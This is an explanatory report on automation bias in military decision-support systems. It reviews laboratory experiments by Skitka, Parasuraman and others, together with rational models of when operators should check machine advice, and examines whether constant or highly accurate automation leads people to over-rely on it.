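# Automation bias in military decision-support systems: how the accuracy of advice affects over-reliance

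## What automation bias is and how the accuracy of advice can differ

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking. This saves time and does no harm when the machine is right, but when it is wrong, the person repeats its mistake, sometimes even with the correct information in plain view. Psychologists working with NASA studied the problem in simulated cockpits during the 1990s. It now also matters to armed forces, which are adopting software that identifies aircraft, proposes targets and sorts intelligence.

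An operator might have ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. She can see the features that distinguish the two, which are the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Next to the picture, software has labelled the aircraft hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on almost exactly this task, with a limit of ten or seven seconds for each aircraft. Operators face similar tasks in practice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification played a part.

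The operator's software is a decision-support system, which gives her information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to her. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe how the risks differ in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person acts on it. The danger of a decision-support system's errors therefore depends on how often people accept them.

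Some of these systems describe a situation, for instance by filtering and flagging incoming reports. Others forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. According to Kahn and colleagues, present uses include telling friendly from enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies, collecting intelligence and setting priorities for medical care. Most military systems are still in development, but some are in use. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that the American programme Maven combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text and detects objects in them. AI also helped US forces find and choose targets in Iran in 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours.

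### The errors and their names

If the hostile label is false and the operator accepts it without looking at the wings and tail, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. She makes an omission error if the software fails to flag an enemy aircraft and she misses it too because no warning came. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct label, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Calibrated reliance is between these extremes, and means relying on the machine as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants.

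Military studies still quote the definition of automation bias from a 1996 book chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automated advice as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to accept the machine's answer and stop looking for more information. Horowitz and Kahn use a different test, under which people show automation bias when they rely on an algorithm more than its reliability justifies.

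A decision can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If cloud hides the aircraft and the software is right nine times in ten, it makes sense for the operator to accept its label, although she will be wrong one time in ten. Those mistakes are commission errors, but her reliance is not excessive. In the harder rounds of their experiment, Kahn and colleagues hid one of the three distinguishing features entirely, so participants could not verify the advice. They therefore counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the answer.

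Researchers use the related term "complacency" for monitoring tasks, where it means checking an automated system too seldom to notice when it fails. An officer who watches software sort hundreds of radar tracks and gradually stops spot-checking them is complacent, even on a day when the software makes no mistakes. In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley classed both monitoring failures and biased decisions as "misuse" of automation. They called the neglect of automation "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause.

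Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" implies a cause for the behaviour, which may be the wrong one. It suggests training and new procedures as remedies, although these do not address all the causes. For example, a commission error can arise in at least two ways: the operator may never have looked at the tail, or she may have seen that it did not fit but trusted the software's label over her own eyes. Telling her to look harder would help only in the first case.

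### Skitka's experiment with students

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report on a research programme with NASA, shows how large these errors can be by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who did the same work without one. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

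There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed on 12 events, giving no prompt for six and a wrong directive for the other six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
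|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| The 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The 12 on which the aid failed (by subtraction) | 5.64 | 11.83 |

The aid clearly helped students on ordinary events, but when it failed, students who had it did much worse than those without it. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, while unaided students missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives, even though the gauges on the same screen were always correct. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

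The discussion in Skitka's report does not always match its results. It presents 88.67 against 83.68 as an improvement on ordinary events, but those scores cover all 100 events. It also gives the aided students' accuracy on the unprompted events as 65%, but the results imply 59%. The 65% figure is for the wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same 41% and 3% for missed events in its account of the version published in 1999.

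On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its directives were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate afterwards was about 82%. They had followed most of the wrong directives even though they believed, at least in retrospect, that nearly one directive in five was wrong. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. The report is inconsistent about whether students with a lower opinion of the aid's accuracy made fewer errors. Its table of correlations suggests that they did, but its text suggests that they did not.

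### Two ways of counting the errors

The experiment also shows why a single error rate can be misleading. The following rate on wrong advice, the share of wrong advice that a person follows, was 65%. Yet the team error rate, the share of all cases that person and machine together get wrong, fell from about 16% without the aid to about 11% with it. The students with the aid made roughly eleven fewer errors on the ordinary events and six more on the events where the aid failed.

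An air force could introduce a classifier and see its operators make fewer mistakes overall, even though they accept most of the classifier's own mistakes. Whether the classifier is worth using depends partly on how much harm the errors do. Missing a gauge in the simulator did no harm, but in air defence, shooting down one friendly aircraft may outweigh making many correct identifications a few seconds sooner.

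The net benefit of an aid also depends on how often it fails. If the gain on each ordinary event and the loss on each failure stayed the same, an aid that failed on about a fifth of the events would have brought these students no net benefit. But that calculation assumes that people treat a less accurate aid exactly as they treat a more accurate one. They may well check a less accurate aid more, and so follow its advice less often.

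### The accuracy profile

"Accuracy" in this field usually means one number, the share of cases in which the machine is right. Many studies call it "reliability". One number leaves out a good deal of what an operator experiences, and Parasuraman and Riley already listed reliability and consistency as separate influences on how well people monitor a machine. It helps to separate five things, which together make up an accuracy profile:

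- The level is the overall share of correct cases. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 aircraft correctly has a level of 90%.
- Constancy is whether that share stays the same from one period to the next. One classifier may be right on 90% of aircraft every week, and another on all of them one week and 80% the next.
- Rarity is how seldom an operator meets a failure. At 90% accuracy, a crew that handles 100 radar tracks a day sees ten failures a day, while a crew that handles ten tracks a month sees one a month.
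- The type of failure is what the machine does when it is wrong. A targeting system may mark a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, or it may leave a real launcher unmarked.
- The conditions of failure are the circumstances in which the errors occur. An image classifier may work well in clear weather and fail in fog, or when the enemy uses decoys.

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can differ in when they make errors, what kind they make, and how easily operators can detect them. For example, two aircraft classifiers might each be right on 90% of tracks over a year. The first makes errors at a steady rate, mostly by labelling friendly aircraft hostile in good visibility. Its operators see an error every day and can usually recognise it by looking at the aircraft. The second runs for months without a fault, then makes all its errors during a few weeks of electronic jamming, when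 it fails to show enemy aircraft at all. Its operators have had no recent practice in catching errors and have no wrong label to question, and the jamming may have degraded their other sources too. An acceptance test that measured only overall accuracy would give both classifiers the same score.

The conditions under which advice fails matter especially in war, because an opponent can create them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, warns that AI systems are particularly vulnerable when opponents try to deceive them or tamper with their data. It also names human over-reliance as a risk of decision-support systems. These two risks make each other worse if the enemy can choose when the advice becomes wrong.

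The aid in Skitka's experiment was accurate on 88% of all events. It failed twelve times in about 67 minutes of flying, or once every five and a half minutes. Six of the failures were missing prompts and six were wrong directives, which the experimenters spread evenly over the eight flights. Few armed forces would keep a system in service that failed so often. People who had gone weeks without seeing a failure might have caught fewer of the twelve, or might have become more watchful than the students once a failure surprised them. We can't tell which from this experiment, because every student with an aid had one with the same accuracy and pattern of failures.

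Advice can differ in how accurate it is and in how constant that accuracy is. Whether people miss more errors when advice is more accurate is a separate question from whether they miss more when its accuracy is constant, but the military literature can conflate the two. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. From this they infer that "higher algorithmic accuracy increases the likelihood of automation bias". That does not follow from a finding about constancy, because engineers can make a system more accurate without making its accuracy more constant.

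## Why accurate advice should lead people to check less

Checking a machine's advice takes time and attention, and the more often the machine is right, the more of that effort is wasted. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan treated this as a mathematical problem, asking how often a supervisor should sample the process she is watching. The psychologist Neville Moray took up the subject in *Attention, Control, and Sampling Behaviour* (1976). On their approach, an operator who checks an accurate machine less may be using her time well. Other researchers attribute the same behaviour to habit, trust, or the difficulty of watching for rare events. Which explanation is right matters for the claim about constant accuracy, because only some of them imply that constancy has an effect of its own.

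### What a check costs and what it saves

A simple version of the rational account needs four quantities: the machine's accuracy *a*, the chance *s* that a check catches an error, the loss *L* from an uncaught error, and the cost *c* of a check. The advice is wrong with probability 1 − *a*, so a check prevents a loss with probability (1 − *a*)*s*. Checking pays when

(1 − *a*) · *s* · *L* > *c*

Suppose a check catches half of all errors and an uncaught error is 1,000 times as bad as having to make a check. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the machine is wrong more than once in 500 cases, or until its accuracy passes 99.8%. If an error is only ten times as bad as a check, the operator should stop checking at 80%. If fog cuts the chance of catching an error to one in ten, then even at the original stakes checking stops being worthwhile at 99%. This fits earlier research, reported by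 Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that people are more likely to trust a machine's output unduly when it is harder to verify.

Skitka's students thought nearly one directive in five was wrong, and they had reliable gauges to check against. By this rule, they had reason to check only if an error mattered to them more than about five and a half times as much as a glance away from the tracking task. Errors in the simulator harmed nobody, so they may not have mattered that much.

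The same reasoning applies when the machine gives no warning. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a missile launcher, and software flags 95% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles. An unflagged vehicle then has about a 0.6% chance of being a launcher. If engineers raise the detection rate to 99% without adding false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and an analyst has even less reason to search the unflagged vehicles. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that a correct decision process would recommend. They describe a second form among radiologists, who can recall only a limited number of patients for further tests. With a good detection tool, a radiologist may reasonably require stronger signs of cancer before she recalls a patient whom the tool has not flagged. She misses fewer cancers overall, but she misses some that she would have caught without the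 tool.

Even a person who follows the rule perfectly can make worse decisions with advice than without it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which advice arrives before the person decides how much information to gather herself. Suppose an operator must decide whether an aircraft is hostile. She is right half the time if she guesses and 95% of the time if she studies the picture. If an error is ten times as bad as the effort of studying, she should study. If she then gets software that is 90% accurate, and studying the picture as well would raise her accuracy to 97%, the extra seven percentage points are not worth the effort. She accepts the software's label, and her accuracy drops from 95% to 90%. She still comes out ahead because the effort she saves outweighs the additional errors, but in war those errors may harm other people instead of her.

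On this account, whether accuracy is constant matters only if operators can tell good periods from bad ones. Suppose one classifier is always 90% accurate, as in the earlier example, and another alternates between 100% and 80%. If a check catches half the errors and preventing an error is worth the effort of 16 checks, the operator should check whenever accuracy is below 87.5%. She therefore never checks the steady classifier, and ten errors in every hundred aircraft get through. If she knows which weeks are bad, she checks the alternating classifier in those weeks and lets through an average of five errors per hundred. If she can't tell the weeks apart, she never checks that classifier either, and an average of ten get through.

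### Moray's objection to "complacency"

If checking less can be the right policy, a missed failure does not prove that anyone was careless. Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point in 2000, in a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance reprints in *Complacency*. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Moray held that operators are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal. In the example with the 99.8% limit, an operator whose machine is 99.9% accurate should not check at all. She is not complacent by Moray's standard, even though she will accept every wrong label the machine produces.

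A researcher who wants to show complacency therefore has to work out the optimum first. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson attempted this for a flight simulation with one automated task. They found that the best sampling strategy was the same whatever the automation's accuracy. When they applied the model to earlier data, people whose automation had consistently high accuracy monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency would have made them less efficient. The finding that the best strategy didn't vary with accuracy seems to conflict with the idea that accuracy should govern checking, but the two are compatible if every level of accuracy in the data was on the same side of the limit.

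Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray in a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They accepted that complacency needs a benchmark, and defined it as monitoring below some standard or optimal rate, with a visible effect on performance. But they disagreed that missed failures depend only on how often people look. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. These findings do not refute Moray, since an expert with several tasks has good reason to look away from one of them. Parasuraman and Manzey also argued, however, that a person can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, which researchers can test by recording eye movements. This is harder to explain as a sensible use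 of attention, because the person has spent time on the check and learned nothing from it.

Nobody can calculate the optimal amount of checking for an air-defence crew without putting a number on the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft and knowing how accurate the software is that day. In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, someone who failed to perceive the risk has overestimated *a*, while someone who accepted it may have judged the accuracy correctly but put a lower value on *L* than her commander would.

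### Premature cognitive commitment

The idea that constancy itself does harm draws on "premature cognitive commitment", a concept that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy. This is a mindset that forms when a person first encounters a device in a particular context, and that hardens each time she meets it again in the same way. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encouraged such mindsets. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that all of these can occur in an automated cockpit.

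They reasoned that people settle on an opinion of automation early and stop revising it if it always performs equally well, but keep an open mind, and so keep watching, if it performs well in one period and badly in the next. They therefore predicted that people would detect more failures when accuracy varied than when it stayed constant. They expected the two groups to perform equally at first and differ later, because opinions take time to become fixed. Their experiment to test this reasoning is the source of the claim about constant accuracy that military writers now repeat.

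Parasuraman and colleagues expected trouble from any automation that was "unchanging (but less than perfect)", not only from highly accurate automation. But a fixed opinion of the software leads to missed failures only if that opinion is a trusting one. An operator whose software mislabels every third aircraft from her first day might decide, just as prematurely, that it is useless, and check everything. If first impressions do set the opinion, software that works perfectly during training and degrades in combat should be more dangerous than software that improves.

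### How correct advice draws attention away

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by combining attention with trust. How far a person is inclined to depend on a machine varies with her attitude to technology, her current state (such as fatigue), the load from her other tasks, and the machine's accuracy and consistency. When she is busy, she moves attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. Each time she leaves correct advice unchecked without harm, she learns that she can attend less, and her attention declines further.

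When the machine fails, the operator may not look at evidence of the failure, or may look without processing it properly. She then misses the problem or acts on the wrong advice. If she notices the consequences, she trusts the machine less and pays more attention for a while. Her attention therefore depends on the recent balance between uneventful successes and noticed failures. Higher accuracy shifts that balance towards successes, so she checks less, and the longer gaps between failures give her more time to become inattentive.

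An operator can correct her estimate of the software's accuracy only from the errors she notices. If the software is 99% accurate but she notices just one error in five, it seems to her to be right 99.8% of the time. That is the limit in the first example above, at which checking no longer seems worth the effort, although the losses it prevents are actually worth five times that effort. She can therefore follow the rational rule faithfully and still check too little, because her estimate leaves out the errors she missed. Missing alarms are especially likely to go unnoticed, since they leave no wrong label on the screen for anyone to discover later.

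Recent accounts explain over-reliance largely through trust. Romeo and Conti name accuracy as the strongest influence on trust, and write that higher accuracy can make automation bias more likely by reinforcing it. They cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues also rely on, so their statement adds no independent support to the military literature's claim. Over-reliance also does not require trust. Alberdi and colleagues point out that people may depend on a tool they distrust when a case is uncertain and they have no better source. People may also make less effort simply because a tool is there, as they do when they share a job with others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) attributes over-reliance to the effort of thinking, and treats it as often a rational trade-off.

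### Watching for something rare

Vigilance research began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on long watches were missing signals. Studies of vigilance found that people missed more signals as a watch went on, and missed a larger share of them when signals were rare. For a person supervising a machine, the signals to catch are the machine's errors. A classifier that is right 99% of the time makes a tenth as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time. Under this theory, its supervisor will catch a smaller share of them.

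Part of this is again good reasoning. Suppose an operator checks a label and sees something that casts doubt on it. If one label in ten is wrong, and accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one, she should reject it only when what she sees is more than nine times as likely with a wrong label as with a right one. If one label in a thousand is wrong, it must be more than 999 times as likely. The same odd-looking tail can therefore be enough to reject a label from the less accurate classifier but not one from the more accurate classifier. This means the chance *s* that a check catches an error falls as accuracy rises, whereas the simple rule assumes it is fixed.

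Unlike the other accounts, vigilance theory considers how often failures occur over time. A crew that handles few tracks meets failures less often than a busy crew with the same classifier, and should therefore miss a larger share of them. It is less clear how well the theory applies to decision-support systems, because Mackworth's watchkeepers waited for faint signals and had little else to do. An operator who has to respond to every recommendation is seldom idle, even when failures are rare.

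### When better advice produces more errors

All of this concerns the share of the machine's errors that people let through. A commander also needs to know how many errors remain in total. Let *f* be the following rate on wrong advice, and *g* the rate at which people reject right advice and so end up wrong. The machine is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases, and a fraction *f* of these become team errors. It is right in a share *a*, and a fraction *g* of those become team errors too. The team error rate is therefore

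*E* = (1 − *a*)*f* + *a* · *g*

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, 2003) derived the same formula, with different symbols, for radiologists who read X-rays with computer help. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. The students who used it got 53% of those 12 wrong and 5.6% of the other 88, so nearly half of their errors occurred when the aid was right.

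To isolate the effect of following wrong advice, set *g* to zero:

| Accuracy | Following rate on wrong advice | Team error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 94% | 90% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.9% |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 90% to 94% makes the team slightly worse, because the operators' loss of vigilance outweighs the machine's improvement. The machine makes 40% fewer errors, so the team's errors increase if the share of wrong advice that operators follow rises by more than two thirds, from 50% to above 83%. At 99% accuracy, the operators are as uncritical as at 94%, but the team makes less than a fifth of the errors it made at 90%.

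Following the machine can do only limited harm, because people can at most follow all of its wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) states mathematically that a team that always follows the machine is exactly as accurate as the machine. When *g* is zero, the team error rate cannot exceed 1 − *a*. Once 1 − *a* falls below the old team error rate, complacency cannot make the new system worse than the old one. In the table the old rate was 5%, so any system more than 95% accurate is an improvement.

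A popular idea about self-driving cars is that a more accurate car can be more dangerous because its driver stops paying attention. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes a car that is right 99% of the time, whose driver stays alert because she has to grab the wheel every day, and another that is right 99.99% of the time, whose driver relaxes and eventually crashes. The second car makes a hundredth as many errors, so it can be more dangerous only if the first car's driver catches more than 99 of every 100 errors. A driver who sees a lorry ahead may well be that reliable, but an operator with ten seconds to judge the shape of a wing probably is not.

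Smaller valleys are possible even with perfectly rational operators. In the example with the 99.8% limit, when the machine's accuracy is just below the limit, the operator checks everything and catches half of the machine's errors, so 0.1% of all cases go wrong. Just above the limit, she stops checking and the error rate doubles to 0.2%. It returns to 0.1% only when the machine's accuracy reaches 99.9%.

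The formula describes errors per case and assumes that *f* and *g* are known. Strigini and colleagues warned that radiologists might become less attentive as their tool improved, and trusted the formula only for small changes in accuracy. They added that failures may be too rare for radiologists to notice an improvement, in which case *f* would not change. An army might also respond to better software by processing more targets, which could increase total errors even as the error rate fell. A team error rate of 5% on 100 targets produces five errors, while 0.9% on 1,000 targets produces nine.

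The benefit of a more accurate tool also depends on which cases it improves on. Strigini and colleagues worked through an invented but realistic example in which 90% of cancers were easy to find and 10% were difficult. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on the easy cancers barely changed the share of cancers missed by radiologists using it, from 18.9% to 18.7%, because they found most of the easy ones with or without a prompt. The same cut on the difficult cancers lowered the share to 17.1%. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about people who either accept a classifier's answer or put in the effort to solve the problem themselves. A less accurate classifier can serve them better if it is right more often in the cases where they would accept its answer.

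Rejecting correct advice can also undo the guarantee. In the model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people treat the machine's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. An operator who misjudges a wing may count it twice, once in her own judgment and once in the software's, and overrule a correct label that already accounted for the wing along with all the other evidence. When the overlap in evidence is large enough, a more capable machine makes the team less accurate. The overlap has to exceed one half for people who give the machine its full rational weight, and about 86% for the workers in the paper's empirical example, who gave it only about a quarter of that weight. AI assistance raised those workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points.

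The theories make different predictions about the share of a machine's errors that people will miss or follow:

| Theory | Higher level of accuracy | Constant rather than variable accuracy | Rarer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational checking | More, once checking stops paying | More only if people can tell good periods from bad | No effect if people know the true accuracy |
| Premature cognitive commitment | No clear prediction | More, and increasingly so over time | No clear prediction |
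| Attention and trust | More | More, if consistency strengthens trust | More, because fewer failures restore attention |
| Vigilance | More, because failures become rarer | No separate prediction | More, especially late in a long watch |

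## Laboratory experiments on constant and changing accuracy

Premature cognitive commitment is the only one of these theories in which constant accuracy plays a large role of its own. Parasuraman and colleagues, who applied the idea to automation, also ran the experiment that tests it. They described the experiment in a 1992 report for the US Navy, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published it with a second one in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993).

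### Four gauges and two other jobs

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 worked on three tasks displayed on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving symbol in the middle of a window. They also switched an aircraft's fuel pumps on and off to hold two main tanks at a set level. The third task was to monitor four temperature and pressure gauges, though software did most of the monitoring for them.

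A pointer normally wobbled around the middle of its gauge, and a fault moved it off centre. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. If she failed to do so, she made an omission error. The fault then cleared itself, and the screen did not show that she had missed it.

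Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable moments. The experimenters varied how many of them the software caught:

| Group | Faults caught by the software in each block | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high accuracy | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant low accuracy | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable accuracy | 14 and 9 in alternating blocks | 2 and 7 in alternating blocks |

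(Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the low level as 52%, but nine faults out of 16 is 56.25%, as in the original report.)

Half the people in the variable-accuracy group began with a high-accuracy block and half with a low-accuracy one. Their software caught 72% of faults on average, the same as the average for the two constant-accuracy groups combined. This match is the best feature of the design, because any difference between people with constant and variable accuracy should then come from constancy.

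Each participant completed twelve blocks in four half-hour sessions. For the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a total breakdown, so participants had to handle all 16 faults themselves.

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand and were told to give each equal attention. The experimenters then told them that software would take over the gauges, so they should concentrate on the other two tasks. They also warned participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Participants who seldom checked the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. This may help explain why people missed so many faults, but it doesn't explain why one group missed more than the other, since both groups heard the same instructions.

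### What people missed

Participants with variable accuracy caught 82% of the faults that the software missed. Participants with constant accuracy caught 33%.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, as expected, because the software had not yet changed for either group. From the second block onwards the difference was significant, and it grew. The variable group passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group stayed low. This matches the prediction that the groups would start out equal and drift apart, although 20 minutes is rather soon for a gap to appear if the theory is that opinions harden with repetition.

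When the software shut down, people used to constant accuracy improved but never caught up with the other group. They were now doing by hand a task that both groups had done by hand during practice, with similar, high detection rates. Faults arrived about every 40 seconds, and no red light ever came on. Whatever habit they had formed persisted despite these fairly obvious signs that the software had stopped working.

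Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the variable group did not respond more slowly and was no worse at tracking and fuel management. This is some evidence against the theory of rational checking, since people with constant accuracy gained nothing measurable on the other tasks by neglecting the gauges. They may have saved some effort, which the experiment did not measure.

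People whose software consistently missed seven faults in 16 did about as badly as people whose software consistently missed two, and the difference was not significant. Later accounts tend to leave out this result, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. If high accuracy made people less alert, the group with the less accurate software should have been much more alert. Vigilance theory also predicts that this group would catch a larger share of the failures, because it had three and a half times as many to find.

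The evidence that constancy mattered is fairly strong, but this null result is much weaker evidence that the level of accuracy did not matter. If the experimenters split the groups evenly, only six people used a system with constant high accuracy and six used one with constant low accuracy. With groups that small, the averages would have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

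Participants may have kept trusting software that missed 44% of faults partly because they didn't notice many of the misses. In each block, a participant with constant low accuracy saw the red light come on for nine faults, while the software missed seven. If she caught a third of those failures, or about 2.3, the software would have seemed about 80% accurate to her. The same calculation gives more than 95% for constant high accuracy, against a true figure of 87.5%, and 76% for variable accuracy, close to the true 72%. Unnoticed failures may therefore have kept people inattentive, but they don't explain why people with constant accuracy became inattentive in the first place.

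It is also unclear how the variable group stayed alert. Its members may have kept an open mind about the software, in line with the theory. They might instead have learned to recognise a bad block after two or three failures and watched more closely until it ended, which would be rational checking. In that case they should have caught a larger share of failures in the bad blocks than in the good ones. The 1992 report averages the results of people who started with a good block and people who started with a bad one, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

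### When the gauges were the only task

The 1993 paper's second experiment included 16 of its 40 participants. Their only task was to monitor the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not accuracy was constant. In these experiments, constant accuracy therefore did harm only when people had other tasks to attend to at the same time.

For a time, many researchers thought automation bias occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested that view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of research from 1983 to 2015. They kept 40 of 890 papers, six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to diagnose something and the machine's answer was complicated to check.

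The two findings are compatible. A person with nothing else to do can see at a glance whether a pointer is off centre, but deciding whether a blurred shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher takes longer and may not succeed. The fact that people did well with the gauges alone therefore doesn't establish that an intelligence analyst with only one task is safe from over-reliance. It would also be a guess to say that constant accuracy makes her performance worse, since the experiment found an effect of constancy only among people doing three tasks at once.

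### Missed faults per block

Applying the detection rates of 33% and 82% to the number of failures in each condition gives a rough team error rate, shown in the last column:

| Software | Failures per block | Failures the person also misses | Share of all 16 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high accuracy | 2 | 1.3 | 8% |
| Constant low accuracy | 7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| Variable accuracy | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5% |

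The calculation assumes that both constant groups caught exactly a third of failures, but the report states only that they did not differ significantly. The ranking is still fairly reliable, because the group whose software had constant high accuracy would have had to catch about 60% of its failures to match the variable group.

The variable software thus left fewer faults uncorrected, even though it failed more than twice as often. Even a result this favourable doesn't show that engineers should build variable software. Constant software that caught 92.4% of faults would leave the same 0.8 uncorrected per block, even if people still caught only a third of its failures. At 99%, it would leave about 0.1. Variable software also makes more work for people, who have to correct almost four faults per block instead of fewer than one.

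The argument for keeping people alert is stronger if the software sometimes stops working altogether. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if accuracy had been between 99% and 100%. Suppose people still catch a third of faults after software with constant accuracy fails, and 82% after software with variable accuracy fails. They would miss about 11 faults per block after the constant software failed and three after the variable software failed. Constant software with 99% accuracy would then be the better choice unless it was out of action for more than about one block in twelve. People in the experiment did improve after the shutdown, which would raise this limit, but an air-defence unit that expects weeks of jamming might still exceed it.

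### Repeating the experiment

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* also describes 24 non-pilots who did the same three tasks and caught significantly fewer failures when accuracy was constant. The number of people and the set-up match the founding experiment so closely that the participants may be the same, so counting this as a second confirmation is risky. The paper's main question was whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. It compared monitoring with personality measures, including a rating scale for "complacency potential" that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had developed, according to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021). In 2001 Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues at NASA also focused on which people become complacent, rather than which machines make them complacent, in a study of 40 undergraduates.

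In 1997 Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people had monitored the gauges poorly in the original set-up because the gauges were off to the side, away from the tasks that needed constant attention. They moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and tested twelve non-pilots, six with constant accuracy and six with variable accuracy. Those with constant accuracy again monitored poorly, so the position of the gauges was not the cause. However, the constant group's software was always 87.5% accurate, and there was no group with constant low accuracy. The variable group's software was less accurate on average as well as less constant, and either difference could have kept people alert.

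Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto restored the missing group in 2004. They used 24 participants, twelve blocks and the same levels of accuracy, and added a camera that recorded 30 times a second where people were looking. According to the summary in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, people with constant high accuracy caught fewer failures than any other group, and they looked at the gauges significantly less. Even the group with constant low accuracy caught more failures, although its counterpart in the founding experiment had done about as badly as the group with constant high accuracy.

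The 2004 results only partly replicate the 1992 results, and the difference affects the central claim. In the 1992 results, constant accuracy made people miss more failures, apparently regardless of its level. In the 2004 results, constancy alone was not enough to make people miss failures, because people with constant low accuracy did better than those with constant high accuracy. The newer results may mean that accuracy has to be both constant and high to do harm, but average accuracy could also explain them without constancy. It was 87.5% for constant high, 72% for variable and 56% for constant low. If people simply check less as average accuracy rises, the constant-high group should do worst, which matches the result.

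Neither experiment included a fourth kind of software, with a constant accuracy of 72%, which would have helped to decide between these readings. Another way to decide would be to look only at the variable group's good blocks, in which the software missed two faults, as it did for the constant-high group. If people in the variable group still caught more of those faults, then their memory of bad blocks, or their doubts about the next one, must have kept them watching.

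Bagheri and Jamieson offered an explanation based on the level of accuracy. Because failures came at random, a person had to look at the gauges just as often to catch two in a block as to catch seven. They calculated that the best rate was one look every 4.3 seconds, or about 140 per block. A person looking that often would find seven failures in a block when accuracy was low but only two when it was high. If finding a failure rewards the person for looking, people with accurate software get far less encouragement to continue, because they are more often "looking for nothing", as Bagheri and Jamieson put it.

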